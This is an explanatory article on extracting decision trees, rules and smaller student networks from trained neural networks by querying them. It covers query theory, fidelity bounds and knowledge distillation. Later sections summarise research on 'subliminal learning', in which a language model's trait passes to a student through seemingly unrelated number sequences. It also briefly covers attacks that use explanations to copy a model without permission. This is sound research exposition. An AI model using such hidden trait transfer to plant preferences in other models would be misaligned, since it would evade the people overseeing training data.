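# Extracting decision trees, graphs, programs and logic programs from trained neural networks by querying them

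## What it means to extract a model by querying a network

Extracting a model from a neural network by querying it means giving the trained network chosen inputs, recording its outputs, and using that record to build a second model that behaves like the network. The second model is usually readable by a person, such as a decision tree, a set of if-then rules or a short program, although some methods produce a smaller network. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), Craven counts a method published by Saito and Nakano in 1988 among the earliest attempts. Their method tested candidate rules by switching a network's inputs on and off and checking how its classification changed.

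### The network as a function

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs on a set of example inputs are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, so the network is a mathematical function f with one output f(x) for each input x. For classification, a last step turns the output number into a label, such as "yes" if it exceeds 0.5 and "no" otherwise.

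The running example is a very small network with three yes/no inputs, a, b and c, that outputs yes when at least two of them are yes. A single unit can compute this. Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no and has weight 4, and the bias is −6, so the unit's sum is s = 4(a + b + c) − 6. The logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−s)) then converts s to a value between 0 and 1. The outputs are as follows.

| a | b | c | Unit's output | Network's answer |
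|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.002 | no |
| no | no | yes | 0.12 | no |
| no | yes | no | 0.12 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.88 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.12 | no |
| yes | no | yes | 0.88 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.88 | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.998 | yes |

These eight rows are the whole function, and later sections write it in each of the forms that an extracted model can take.

A person could read the function of a network with one unit and four parameters from its weights, but this soon becomes impossible as networks grow. The networks in Craven's experiments had on average between 267 and 10,839 weights and biases, depending on the task (the upper figure is for groups of twenty networks working together). Networks are also hard to read because the effect of one input often depends on the values of others, and a feature that means something to a person may correspond to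 a pattern across many units, each of which also contributes to other features.

There are several reasons to want a readable substitute for a network. Craven's first is validation, because the users of a medical diagnosis system, for example, want to know how it reaches its decisions before they rely on it. He also lists discovery, since a network may have picked up a regularity in the data that nobody had noticed, and explaining single decisions. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025), a review of 132 extraction methods, mentions finding the kinds of input that a network gets wrong, or gets right by unethical means, and comparing two networks trained for the same job. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, quote a remark by Rudin and co-authors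 that "understandable models have understandable flaws."

Craven argues for extracting a decision tree from a network, rather than learning one directly from the original data, because networks learn better on some tasks. On a task of diagnosing telephone-line faults, his networks classified 65.3% of unseen cases correctly, while two tree-learning programs scored 60.7% and 60.4%. Trees he extracted from the networks reached 63.3%, keeping part of the networks' advantage in a readable form. The networks started with more information, because their design drew on the rules of an existing expert system, while the tree learners used only the data.

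### Questions to an oracle

The vocabulary for such questions comes from learning theory. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies a learner that must identify an unknown set by asking fixed kinds of questions to an oracle, any source that answers them correctly. In extraction, the oracle is the trained network, and the unknown set is the set of inputs for which the network outputs yes.

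A membership query gives the oracle one input, and the oracle replies whether it belongs to the set. For a network, this means running it once and reading off f(x). If there are more than two labels, the reply is the label. An equivalence query gives the oracle an entire model g, and the oracle replies yes if g(x) = f(x) for every input x. Otherwise it returns a counterexample, an input on which g and f disagree. In the running example, the model "yes exactly when a is yes" has two counterexamples, the input where only a is yes and the input where only a is no. Angluin lets the oracle return either, and requires a learning method to succeed whichever it gets.

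Her paper defines further kinds of query, of which the subset query matters most for rules. It tests whether every input that satisfies a description belongs to the set, so checking the rule "if a and b, then yes" takes one subset query. Craven built an early method on subset queries but later gave them up. He argues that membership queries take less computation and work on almost any learned model, whereas the available procedures for checking a rule against a network with several layers might confirm only rules that were narrower than necessary.

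Membership queries can be answered quickly and in any quantity by running the network, but an equivalence query requires comparing the network with the extracted model on every possible input. Three binary inputs give eight cases to check, thirty give more than a billion, and real-valued inputs can't be listed exhaustively. Checking without going through every input is also hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that deciding whether a rule holds for a network on all inputs is co-NP-hard if the rule's conditions can combine linear inequalities freely. Roughly, this means the problem is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. Practical methods therefore often replace the equivalence query with random sampling, as *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026)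 does.

In general, a finite number of membership queries alone does not determine the function, as *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes. Even in the running example, seven of the eight answers leave two possible functions, which differ on the last row. Angluin gives a worse case. Suppose the learner knows that the function outputs yes on exactly one string of n binary digits and has to find that string. In the worst case, each query returns "no" and rules out a single candidate, so the learner may need 2^n − 1 queries, or 1,048,575 for n = 20. Equivalence queries do not help if each proposed function also outputs yes on exactly one string, because the oracle can return that string as the counterexample, which rules out only one candidate.

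The problem therefore includes a target form, which is the kind of model the learner may propose, including any limit on its size. An example is a decision tree with at most 15 tests. Angluin assumes that at least one of the permitted descriptions fits the unknown set exactly. This assumption often fails in extraction. If no tree with at most 15 tests reproduces a given network, the learner will never receive a yes for any proposal in that target form. Craven designed his method on the conjecture that this is usually the case, and that the sensible aim is the closest match a small model can give.

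### Fidelity and accuracy

Closeness to the network and closeness to the truth are separate measures. Let D be a probability distribution over inputs, f the network, g the extracted model and y(x) the true answer for x. Then

- fidelity is the probability, for x drawn from D, that g(x) = f(x);
- accuracy is the probability, for x drawn from D, that g(x) = y(x).

For ten equally likely inputs, the table below compares a network that has learned its task badly, a model extracted from it, and another model not extracted from the network.

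| Input | True answer | Network | Extracted model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 6 | no | no | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no |
| 8 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 9 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 10 | no | yes | yes | yes |

The extracted model differs from the network only on input 7, so its fidelity is 90%. Its accuracy is 40%, because it repeats all five of the network's mistakes and adds one. The second model is 90% accurate but agrees with the network on only six of the ten inputs. It is better for someone who needs correct answers, but it would mislead someone who needs to find out what the network does, because it gives the correct answer on four of the five inputs the network gets wrong.

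The network's accuracy and the extracted model's fidelity together limit how accurate the extracted model can be. If the network's accuracy is A and the fidelity is F, the extracted model's accuracy lies between A + F − 1, when the network's errors and the copying errors add up, and 1 − |A − F|, when they cancel as far as possible. In the table this gives a range from 40% to 60%. Craven's telephone trees agreed with their networks on 89.3% of unseen cases. The networks were 65.3% accurate, so the trees' accuracy had to fall between 54.6% and 76.0%. Craven measured 63.3%, near the middle of that range.

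Both numbers depend on D. The model "yes whenever a is yes" agrees with the running example on six of the eight rows, so its fidelity is 75% if all rows are equally likely. If the other two rows never occur in practice, its fidelity is 100%, and if only those two occur, it is zero. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without its distribution. Craven measured fidelity on test cases held out from the extraction, so they reflected how often each kind of input occurs in the task.

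### With and without a look inside

Everything described so far uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers in the 1990s called such methods pedagogical. In their survey of work combining networks with decision trees, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) call methods decompositional if they use the weights or the activations of internal units, and eclectic if they combine the two approaches. Ciatto and colleagues, who build on *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), classify any method that inspects the internal parameters, even in part, as decompositional. The standard pedagogical example is TREPAN, the tree-growing method that Craven and Shavlik (1995) introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

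In the running example, a decompositional method uses the three weights of 4 and the bias of −6. One weight cannot outweigh the bias but any two can, so the rule "at least two of three" follows without any queries. A pedagogical method that knows nothing else about the function must query all eight inputs to be certain of the rule. However, it would need the same eight queries for a network with ten thousand units that computed the same table.

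Many decompositional methods treat each internal unit as either fully on or fully off, which Craven points out is often false. The rule sets they produce also tend to grow with the network, even when the function it computes is no more complex. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), which aims to combine decompositional and pedagogical methods, reports that decompositional methods typically scale only to very small networks because the search grows exponentially with the number of attributes. However, they can guarantee that a rule holds for every input it covers, which a sample of the network's answers cannot do. For example, Craven describes a method by Gallant that passes whole ranges of values through the layers and accepts a rule only if the output label is the same across the entire range. What follows is mainly about pedagogical methods, with the other two kinds included for comparison.

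### What the methods trade

Four quantities pull against one another in every method: fidelity, the size of the extracted model, the number of queries and the computing time.

In the running example, with all eight rows equally likely and a tree that tests one input at a time, higher fidelity requires a larger tree. A tree with no tests, which always answers no, matches four rows. The best tree with one test matches six, the best with three tests matches seven, and a perfect match takes five tests. The measured size also depends on what counts as one test. Craven allows a single test of the form "at least two of a, b, c", which reduces the perfect tree to one test, though a reader still has to keep three inputs in mind. He therefore reports both the number of tests and the number of times inputs appear in a tree.

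Theorists judge learning with an oracle by the number of queries and the computing time it needs, as in *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025), and reducing one can make the other impractically large. Angluin describes a strategy that keeps a list of every candidate still compatible with the answers. Each equivalence query proposes the function that gives the list's majority output on every input. A counterexample then rules out at least half the list, so N candidates require at most log₂ N queries. There are roughly 6 × 10^41 ways to write a decision tree of at most 15 tests on 100 yes/no inputs. If one of them matches the network, fewer than 140 equivalence queries would find the network's function, but no computer could hold the list.

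## Choosing the queries and deciding how many are enough

Most extraction methods cannot query the network on every possible input, so their results depend on which inputs they choose and how many. The distribution from which a method draws these inputs, called the query distribution, affects both the extracted model and its fidelity score.

### Where the inputs come from

The simplest source of queries is the network's own training set. The method runs the network on each training input and replaces the original label with the network's output. These inputs are realistic, but if the network has fitted its training data perfectly, its outputs match the original labels and relabelling adds nothing. The training set may also be too small. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) extracts decision trees from a model that predicts diabetes risk, trained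 on 404 patients. Five levels of yes/no tests split 404 patients into 32 groups with fewer than 13 patients each on average, and the choice of any further test would depend heavily on chance.

Newly generated inputs remove that limit because the network can label any number of them. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, mention using synthetic data for this purpose if its distribution is close to that of the real data. Uniform sampling, which makes every value in a feature's range equally likely, usually doesn't meet this condition. For example, an image made of uniformly random pixels looks like noise.

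Queries can imitate the training data more closely if each feature is drawn from its own distribution in that data, independently of the other features. TREPAN draws its extra queries from distributions of this kind. When features are correlated, however, this method can produce impossible cases. If half of a clinic's patients are men and 10% of all patients are pregnant, about 5% of the queries will describe pregnant men.

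| Case | Real patients | Drawn feature by feature |
|---|---|---|
| man, not pregnant | 50% | 45% |
| man, pregnant | 0% | 5% |
| woman, not pregnant | 40% | 45% |
| woman, pregnant | 10% | 5% |

Half of the pregnant patients in the artificial sample are men. The training data included no such patients, so it did not constrain the network's answers for them. A tree grown from the sample may use some of its tests to reproduce these arbitrary answers, while pregnant women appear only half as often as they should. The problem grows with the number of features. With ten independent pairs of features like this one, 40% of the artificial patients would have at least one impossible combination.

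Bastani and colleagues therefore fit a joint distribution, a mixture of Gaussians (bell curves), to the training inputs. The mixture consists of several groups, each with its own share of the population and its own mean and spread for every feature. To generate an input, the program picks a group with probability equal to its share, then draws each feature from that group's bell curve for the feature. In a population of children and adults, one group might have small heights and low weights and another large heights and high weights. Features remain independent within a group, but the mixture will rarely pair a child's height with an adult's weight. The quality of the fit depends on the data, however. The diabetes data had 384 features, so each group required 768 means and spreads, estimated from 404 patients.

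The mixture can also supply inputs for one particular branch of a tree. The obvious method, rejection sampling, draws from the whole distribution and throws away every input that does not reach the branch. If one input in a thousand reaches it, 1,000 usable inputs take about a million draws. Bastani and colleagues avoid the waste. Suppose the branch requires each feature i to lie between sᵢ and tᵢ, and that group j has share φⱼ, means μⱼᵢ and standard deviations σⱼᵢ. The group's weight within the branch is then proportional to

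φⱼ × ∏ᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. The program picks a group by these weights and draws each feature from the part of its bell curve between the two limits, so every draw is usable.

To see how much this mattered, they extracted ten trees from the diabetes model with each method and compared them in pairs. With 2,000 samples, 52% of corresponding nodes contained the same test under their method and 22% under rejection sampling. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%. On six other classification tests, their method's gain in fidelity over CART, a standard tree learner that generates no new inputs, ranged from 0.003 to 0.082 in F1. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that falls with both missed positives and false positives.

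Another option is to query inputs on which the extracted model and the network are likely to disagree, often those close to the boundary between two answers. Suppose a network outputs yes when a single number between 0 and 1 exceeds some threshold. Ten queries, each at the midpoint of the interval that still contains the threshold, locate it to within 0.001. Uniform random sampling would need about 2,000 queries to narrow the interval as much on average. Boundary queries are useful for building a model, but they over-represent the hard cases, so measuring the model's fidelity requires a separate sample from the distribution of interest. If the network is a policy, that distribution depends on earlier actions, a problem discussed in the section on control policies.

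### Extraction without training data

Banks and hospitals often cannot release the records they used to train a network. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) tested extraction without such records. One of their networks predicted from 23 features whether credit-card clients in Taiwan would default. To create artificial clients, they randomly chose one of five standard families of distribution and its parameters for each feature, then drew the feature's values from that distribution. They queried the network with 10,000 of these clients and trained a decision tree on the network's answers.

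The tree agreed with the network on 82.7% of the artificial clients but on only 25.3% of the real ones. It first tested whether one past monthly payment exceeded 373,000, and it predicted "no default" for every client above that amount. Only 6 of the 30,000 real clients were above it. Of the rest, 29,928 ended in a single leaf that predicted default. Since the tree predicted default for all but 7 real clients, a model that always predicted "no default" would have agreed with the network on about 75% of them. Someone without the real records could measure only the 82.7% agreement, and could not tell from it that the tree fails on real clients.

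This draw was worse than average but not exceptional. Over ten trials on the same data, the sampling scheme gave a mean fidelity of 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 17.6 percentage points. Across eight datasets it averaged 73.2%, compared with 72.8% for uniform inputs and 59.7% for inputs from a standard normal distribution. Uniform inputs produced trees with 96.9% fidelity on a loan dataset but 39.4% on a breast-cancer dataset, and someone without the data could not tell whether uniform inputs would work well. Using more than 10,000 queries did not raise fidelity, which suggests that too few of the inputs were relevant.

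Marton and colleagues propose extracting decision trees without queries. They train many networks on artificial datasets, then train another network, the I-Net, to convert a network's weights into a tree. Its trees averaged 86.2% fidelity on the eight datasets. But the method requires access to the weights, and on the credit data its tree reached only 75.8% fidelity, barely more than always answering "no default" would have.

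### What an answer may contain

The number of queries needed also depends on how much information each answer gives. In the running example, the network's label is "no" both when all three inputs are no and when only a is yes, but the unit's outputs are 0.002 and 0.12. If the network is known to be a single logistic unit, its sum s can be calculated from its output p as s = ln(p/(1 − p)). With unrounded outputs, this gives −6 for the first input and −2 for the second, so the weight of a is 4. Two more queries give the weights of b and c. Four queries determine the whole function, compared with eight when the answers are labels and nothing is known about the network's form.

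Some services return an explanation with each prediction, which can help even more. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, survey attacks that use such explanations, including attempts to copy a company's model without permission. The most informative explanation is the input gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each input. In the running example, the gradient equals p(1 − p) times the three weights, so one query returning both the output and the gradient is enough to recover the unit.

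The survey cites a result by Milli and co-authors for networks with d inputs and one layer of h hidden units. Under certain independence assumptions, the number of gradient queries needed to recover such a network grows no faster than h log h, while the number of label queries grows at least in proportion to d × h. Milli and co-authors also copied a network that recognises handwritten digits, reaching 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. Each gradient contains a number for every one of an image's 784 pixels, so the 10 gradients contained more numbers than the 1,000 labels. Gradient queries therefore help anyone who pays per query or faces a query limit, but needing so few does not mean that the network can be described with little information.

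Gradients are also useful when there are no data. A program can train a second network, called a generator, to produce the queries. To improve the generator, the program needs to know how the target's output responds to small changes in its input. One study in the survey used gradients for this purpose, and its copy of an image classifier reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for an earlier method that didn't use gradients.

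Another kind of explanation is the counterfactual, a nearby input that receives a different answer, which shows where a boundary lies. Using counterfactuals and knowledge of each feature's own distribution, one group reached about 93% fidelity on census data with 1,000 queries. It is often unclear how much the explanations contribute to such a result. Oksuz and colleagues argue that studies should compare against the same method with the same number of queries and no explanations, whereas many also change the query strategy.

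### Counting the queries

Suppose that the answers are plain labels and that someone has fixed an extracted model g before drawing any test queries. Let the disagreement be one minus g's fidelity under the query distribution D. If the disagreement is greater than ε, a random query fails to reveal it with probability less than 1 − ε. For m independent queries, the probability that all of them fail is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). This is no larger than δ if

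m ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 60 queries. If g differed from the network on more than 5% of inputs, the probability that it would match the network on all 60 random queries would be below 5%. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the number of queries to 300, while reducing δ to 0.001 raises it only to 139. The formula does not depend on the number of features.

The calculation breaks down if the method has used the same queries to choose g. Of 1,000 trees that each differ from the network on 5% of inputs, about 46 can be expected to match all 60 answers by luck, and an extraction method looks for exactly those trees that match. The remedy is to bound the probability that any bad model survives. *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of a textbook by Kearns and Vazirani, gives the standard argument for a finite class H of possible models. Each model with disagreement above ε matches all m answers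 with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| such models, so the probability that at least one of them matches is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. Setting this to at most δ leads to

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With that many queries, it is safe to take any model in H that matches the whole sample, however the method found it.

Decision trees with 15 tests on 20 yes/no features have at most 4^15 shapes, 20^15 ways to assign features to the tests and 2^16 ways to label the 16 leaves. The natural logarithm of the product is about 77, so about 1,600 queries are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, although there are more than a million possible inputs. The table gives the number of queries for other classes, with the same ε and δ.

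| Class of models | ln\|H\| | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| one model, fixed in advance | 0 | 60 |
| trees with 15 tests on 20 yes/no features | 77 | 1,600 |
| trees with 15 tests on 100 yes/no features | 101 | 2,080 |
| trees with 15 tests on 20 numerical features, with 32-bit thresholds | 410 | 8,250 |
| all functions of 20 yes/no features | 726,817 | 14.5 million |

Having five times as many features raises the number of queries needed by only 30%, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of features. If the target form is unrestricted, the formula gives more queries than there are inputs. Some restriction is therefore needed to infer anything from a sample about the inputs outside it.

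The formula also requires a model that matches every answer, and there may be no small tree that does this for a large network. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) state fidelity as a PAC guarantee and derive the number of queries needed when the tree disagrees with up to k sampled answers. This number may be too low, because the last steps of their proof substitute the smallest permitted value of m into a term that grows with m. The section on decision trees describes their method, TREPAC.

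A safer method, which needs more queries, uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average. If m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/(2γ²), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured fidelity of every model in H is within γ of its true fidelity under D. For the trees with 15 tests on 20 yes/no features and γ = δ = 0.05, that takes about 16,100 queries. After building a tree, we can instead measure its fidelity to the same precision with 738 new queries.

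Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, their extracted tree will with high probability almost always agree with the tree that the same step-by-step procedure would build from unlimited data. That tree may still match the network poorly, and the theorem does not give the number of samples needed.

### Replacing an equivalence query by a sample

Learning algorithms that use equivalence queries can be run on a real network with the same arithmetic. Angluin replaces each equivalence query with a batch of random inputs from D. The program compares the proposed model with the network on each input in turn. If they differ, the algorithm uses that input as a counterexample to revise the model. If they agree on the whole batch, the program accepts the model and stops. In the running example, with all eight rows equally likely, the model "yes whenever a is yes" is wrong on two rows,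 so finding a counterexample takes four queries on average.

Each batch is another opportunity to accept a bad model by luck. If every batch had 60 queries, ten attempts could together have up to a 50% chance of a wrong acceptance. Angluin keeps the total below δ by allowing attempt number i a chance of only δ/2^i, since δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 and so on never add up to more than δ. Substituting δ/2^i for δ in the formula for a fixed model gives the size of the batch:

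qᵢ = (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)/ε, rounded up.

For ε = δ = 0.05, the first batch has 74 queries, the second 88 and the tenth 199. Ten attempts need at most 1,366 queries, and usually fewer, because a batch ends at its first counterexample.

Random counterexamples can also be more useful than worst-case ones, which may rule out only one candidate each. *The Power of Random Counterexamples* (Angluin and Dohrn, 2017) shows that if the oracle draws counterexamples at random from a known distribution, an expected log₂ N equivalence queries are enough for a class of N candidates, or about 20 for a million candidates. This holds even if every proposal must come from the class. The figure does not include the random inputs a program must try to find each counterexample.

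That search can be very long. For the earlier function that outputs yes on only one string of 20 binary digits, the model "always no" will almost certainly pass a batch of 74 queries drawn from a uniform distribution. Accepting the model is correct by the PAC standard because it disagrees with the function on less than one in a million strings. An exact equivalence query would have returned the one string on which they differ. The section on high fidelity scores discusses whether that string matters in practice.

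All these guarantees apply only to the distribution the queries came from. If no input is more than r times as likely in reality as under that distribution, a disagreement rate of ε under the query distribution implies a rate of at most rε on real inputs. In the clinic example, pregnant women make up 10% of real patients and 5% of artificial ones, so r = 2 and a 5% disagreement rate could rise to at most 10%. With ten independent pairs of features like that one, r rises to 2^10 = 1,024, and the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%. The extracted model may still match the network well on real patients, but only queries about realistic patients can show that.

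## Student networks trained on a teacher's outputs

An extracted model can itself be a neural network, usually one smaller than the oracle. Researchers call this knowledge distillation, and they call the oracle the teacher and the extracted model the student. They run the teacher on a large set of inputs and train the student to closely match the teacher's output for every label. The inputs need no true labels, so they can come from any of the sources described in the previous section.

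### Temperature and soft targets

A classifier computes one score per label and then converts the scores z₁ to z_N into probabilities with a function called softmax:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_N/T)).

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a picture of a BMW, which a network might very occasionally mistake for a garbage truck but far less often for a carrot. If the network's scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 5, 2 and 0, the rounded probabilities are as follows.

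| Label | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 5 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 1 |
| garbage truck | 2 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0 |
| carrot | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0 |

Under the true label, "garbage truck" and "carrot" are equally wrong answers for the picture. The teacher's softened probabilities, called soft targets, show that the picture looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot. Similarly, two handwritten 2s have the same label but different soft targets if one looks slightly like a 3 and the other slightly like a 7.

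The student uses the same temperature during training. It is trained to minimise the cross-entropy −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for label i. Each step pushes the student's score for label i in proportion to (pᵢ − qᵢ)/T. If an untrained student gives all three labels a probability of 1/3, training on the true label alone would push "garbage truck" and "carrot" down equally hard. The teacher's probabilities at T = 1 push "carrot" down 1.1 times as hard as "garbage truck", and those at T = 4 push it down 2.6 times as hard. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

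Someone who can query the teacher but can't see its scores can get the same soft targets by raising each returned probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This method can't recover them if the service has rounded the small probabilities to zero or returns only a label.

### From model compression to distillation

Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model compression*, replaced an ensemble with one smaller, faster model and reported that this usually caused no significant loss in performance. The best classifiers of the time were often ensembles, which combined the outputs of hundreds or thousands of models and were too large and slow for devices such as hearing aids.

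*Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013) applied the idea to deep networks, training shallow students on the teacher's scores instead of its probabilities. Scores contain slightly more information, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scores 10, 20 and 30 give the same probabilities as 0, 10 and 20. Hinton and colleagues showed that matching scores is a special case of their method. At very high temperatures, training on soft targets amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two networks' scores, after shifting each set to average zero. But when their student had only 30 units in each of two hidden layers, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher or lower ones.

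"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) is best known for an experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. A large network made 67 test errors. A smaller one trained on the true labels made 146, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. Another test removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its constant term for the label 3 was far too low. Raising that term cut these errors to 14. Since the student was never trained on a 3, it must have learned what one looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

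The error counts do not show how often the student and teacher agreed. By the bounds on fidelity and accuracy given earlier, a network with 74 errors agrees with one with 67 on between 98.59% and 99.93% of the test images. For the network with 146 errors, the range is 97.87% to 99.21%. Because these ranges overlap, the network with fewer errors did not necessarily agree with the teacher more often.

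### How closely students match their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* In several of their experiments, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so an exact copy was possible. On MNIST, they trained a small teacher on 200 images and its student on the teacher's outputs for several hundred thousand images, and the two agreed on more than 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a student and teacher with 56 layers each agreed on less than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added synthetic images to the student's training set. When the teacher was an ensemble of five such networks, the best of many training schemes reached 86% agreement.

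Two accurate models agree wherever both are right, so part of this agreement would occur without any copying. As a control, Stanton and colleagues trained other students on an unrelated teacher, and these often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. A fidelity of 86% may therefore be weak evidence that a student has copied its particular teacher.

Making the students larger hardly improved their fidelity to the teacher, and more varied inputs raised it only slightly. Other architectures, a larger image collection and a text task gave similar results. The main obstacle was training, because the students often failed to match the teacher even on the inputs they trained on. In a simplified experiment with 20-layer networks, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The teacher's own weights would have given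 perfect agreement, but training did not find them unless the student started close to them. A student that started from a mixture of 37.5% of the teacher's final weights and 62.5% random weights reached nearly 100% agreement, while one that started with 25% of the teacher's weights ended in a different and worse solution.

Low fidelity did not always make a student less accurate. With the 56-layer networks on CIFAR-100, students trained on less data were more accurate than their teacher, and lost this advantage as more data made them match it more closely. Through careful training, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, produced a student that correctly classified 82.8% of images on the much larger ImageNet collection, a record for its architecture.

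Work from 2025 and 2026 still finds that students do not fully match their teachers. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students with the same architecture as their teacher never reached 100% fidelity. Unlike Stanton and colleagues, it found that students whose fidelity improved more also gained more accuracy. It compared each student with one trained on the same amount of data without a teacher. Some of its training sets were small, and copying the teacher may help most when training data is scarce. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation raised agreement with the teacher on reasoning tasks, but that agreement was only weakly related to the student's performance.

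*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tested 30 pairs of teachers and students that classify sprays of particles from collisions. It compared each student's probabilities with its teacher's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Distillation reduced the divergence in all 30 pairs, by more than half on average. However, a student with only 1,000 parameters came no closer to its teacher than the same network trained without a teacher. Distillation removed many more mistakes than it added, but where a student trained alone did better than the teacher, it made the student more likely to repeat the teacher's mistakes.

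### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to them. Cloud and co-authors described this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. In the main experiment, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a language model instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, without the instruction, developed the same preference after training on those numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with other animals, keeping only responses made up of three-digit numbers and separators. In one setting, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

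The effect is strongest when student and teacher start from the same weights. To see why, consider a toy network with one trainable weight w and two outputs, a useful one equal to 2wx and a spare one equal to 3wx, where x is the input. Teacher and student both start at w = 1. Training the teacher on the useful output moves its w to 1.5, so its spare output for x = 1 rises from 3 to 4.5. A student trained only to match the spare output also has to move w to 1.5, so its useful output then equals the teacher's. If the student instead starts from different weights, so that its spare output is −3wx, it has to move w to −1.5 to produce 4.5, and its useful output becomes −3 instead of 3.

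*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses a full-sized version of this set-up. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits and also has spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and trains only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it classifies real digits much better than chance. The paper shows that, for a single small training step, matching the spare outputs cannot push the student's digit scores against the direction in which the teacher learned. This guarantee does not hold if the starting weights differ. The analysis of longer training is less conclusive, because the weights drift and different training examples interfere.

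In ordinary distillation, Stanton and colleagues found no measurable difference from sharing the initial weights, with student and teacher agreeing 77.1% of the time when they shared them and 77.2% when they didn't. A likely reason is that the students trained for hundreds of passes and moved far from their starting point, whereas the argument for subliminal learning assumes that student and teacher stay close.

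For language models, Blank and colleagues attribute the transfer to a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to a network's internal activations. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher largely like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one from the numbers the teacher generates. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated these numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Since different models represent the same concept with different vectors, this account would also explain why the effect rarely passes between them.

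In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much a student and teacher must share for the teacher's preference for an animal to transfer. They used two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table gives the share of runs in which a student's probability of naming the animal was higher than every control's, and the median rise in those runs.

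| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
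| OLMo, different initial weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| one Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer exceeds chance in every row, so shared initial weights are not necessary. They matter a good deal in Pythia, but in OLMo, sharing the training text helped slightly more than sharing initial weights. The medians overstate the typical effect because they exclude unsuccessful runs. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to need long training that made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

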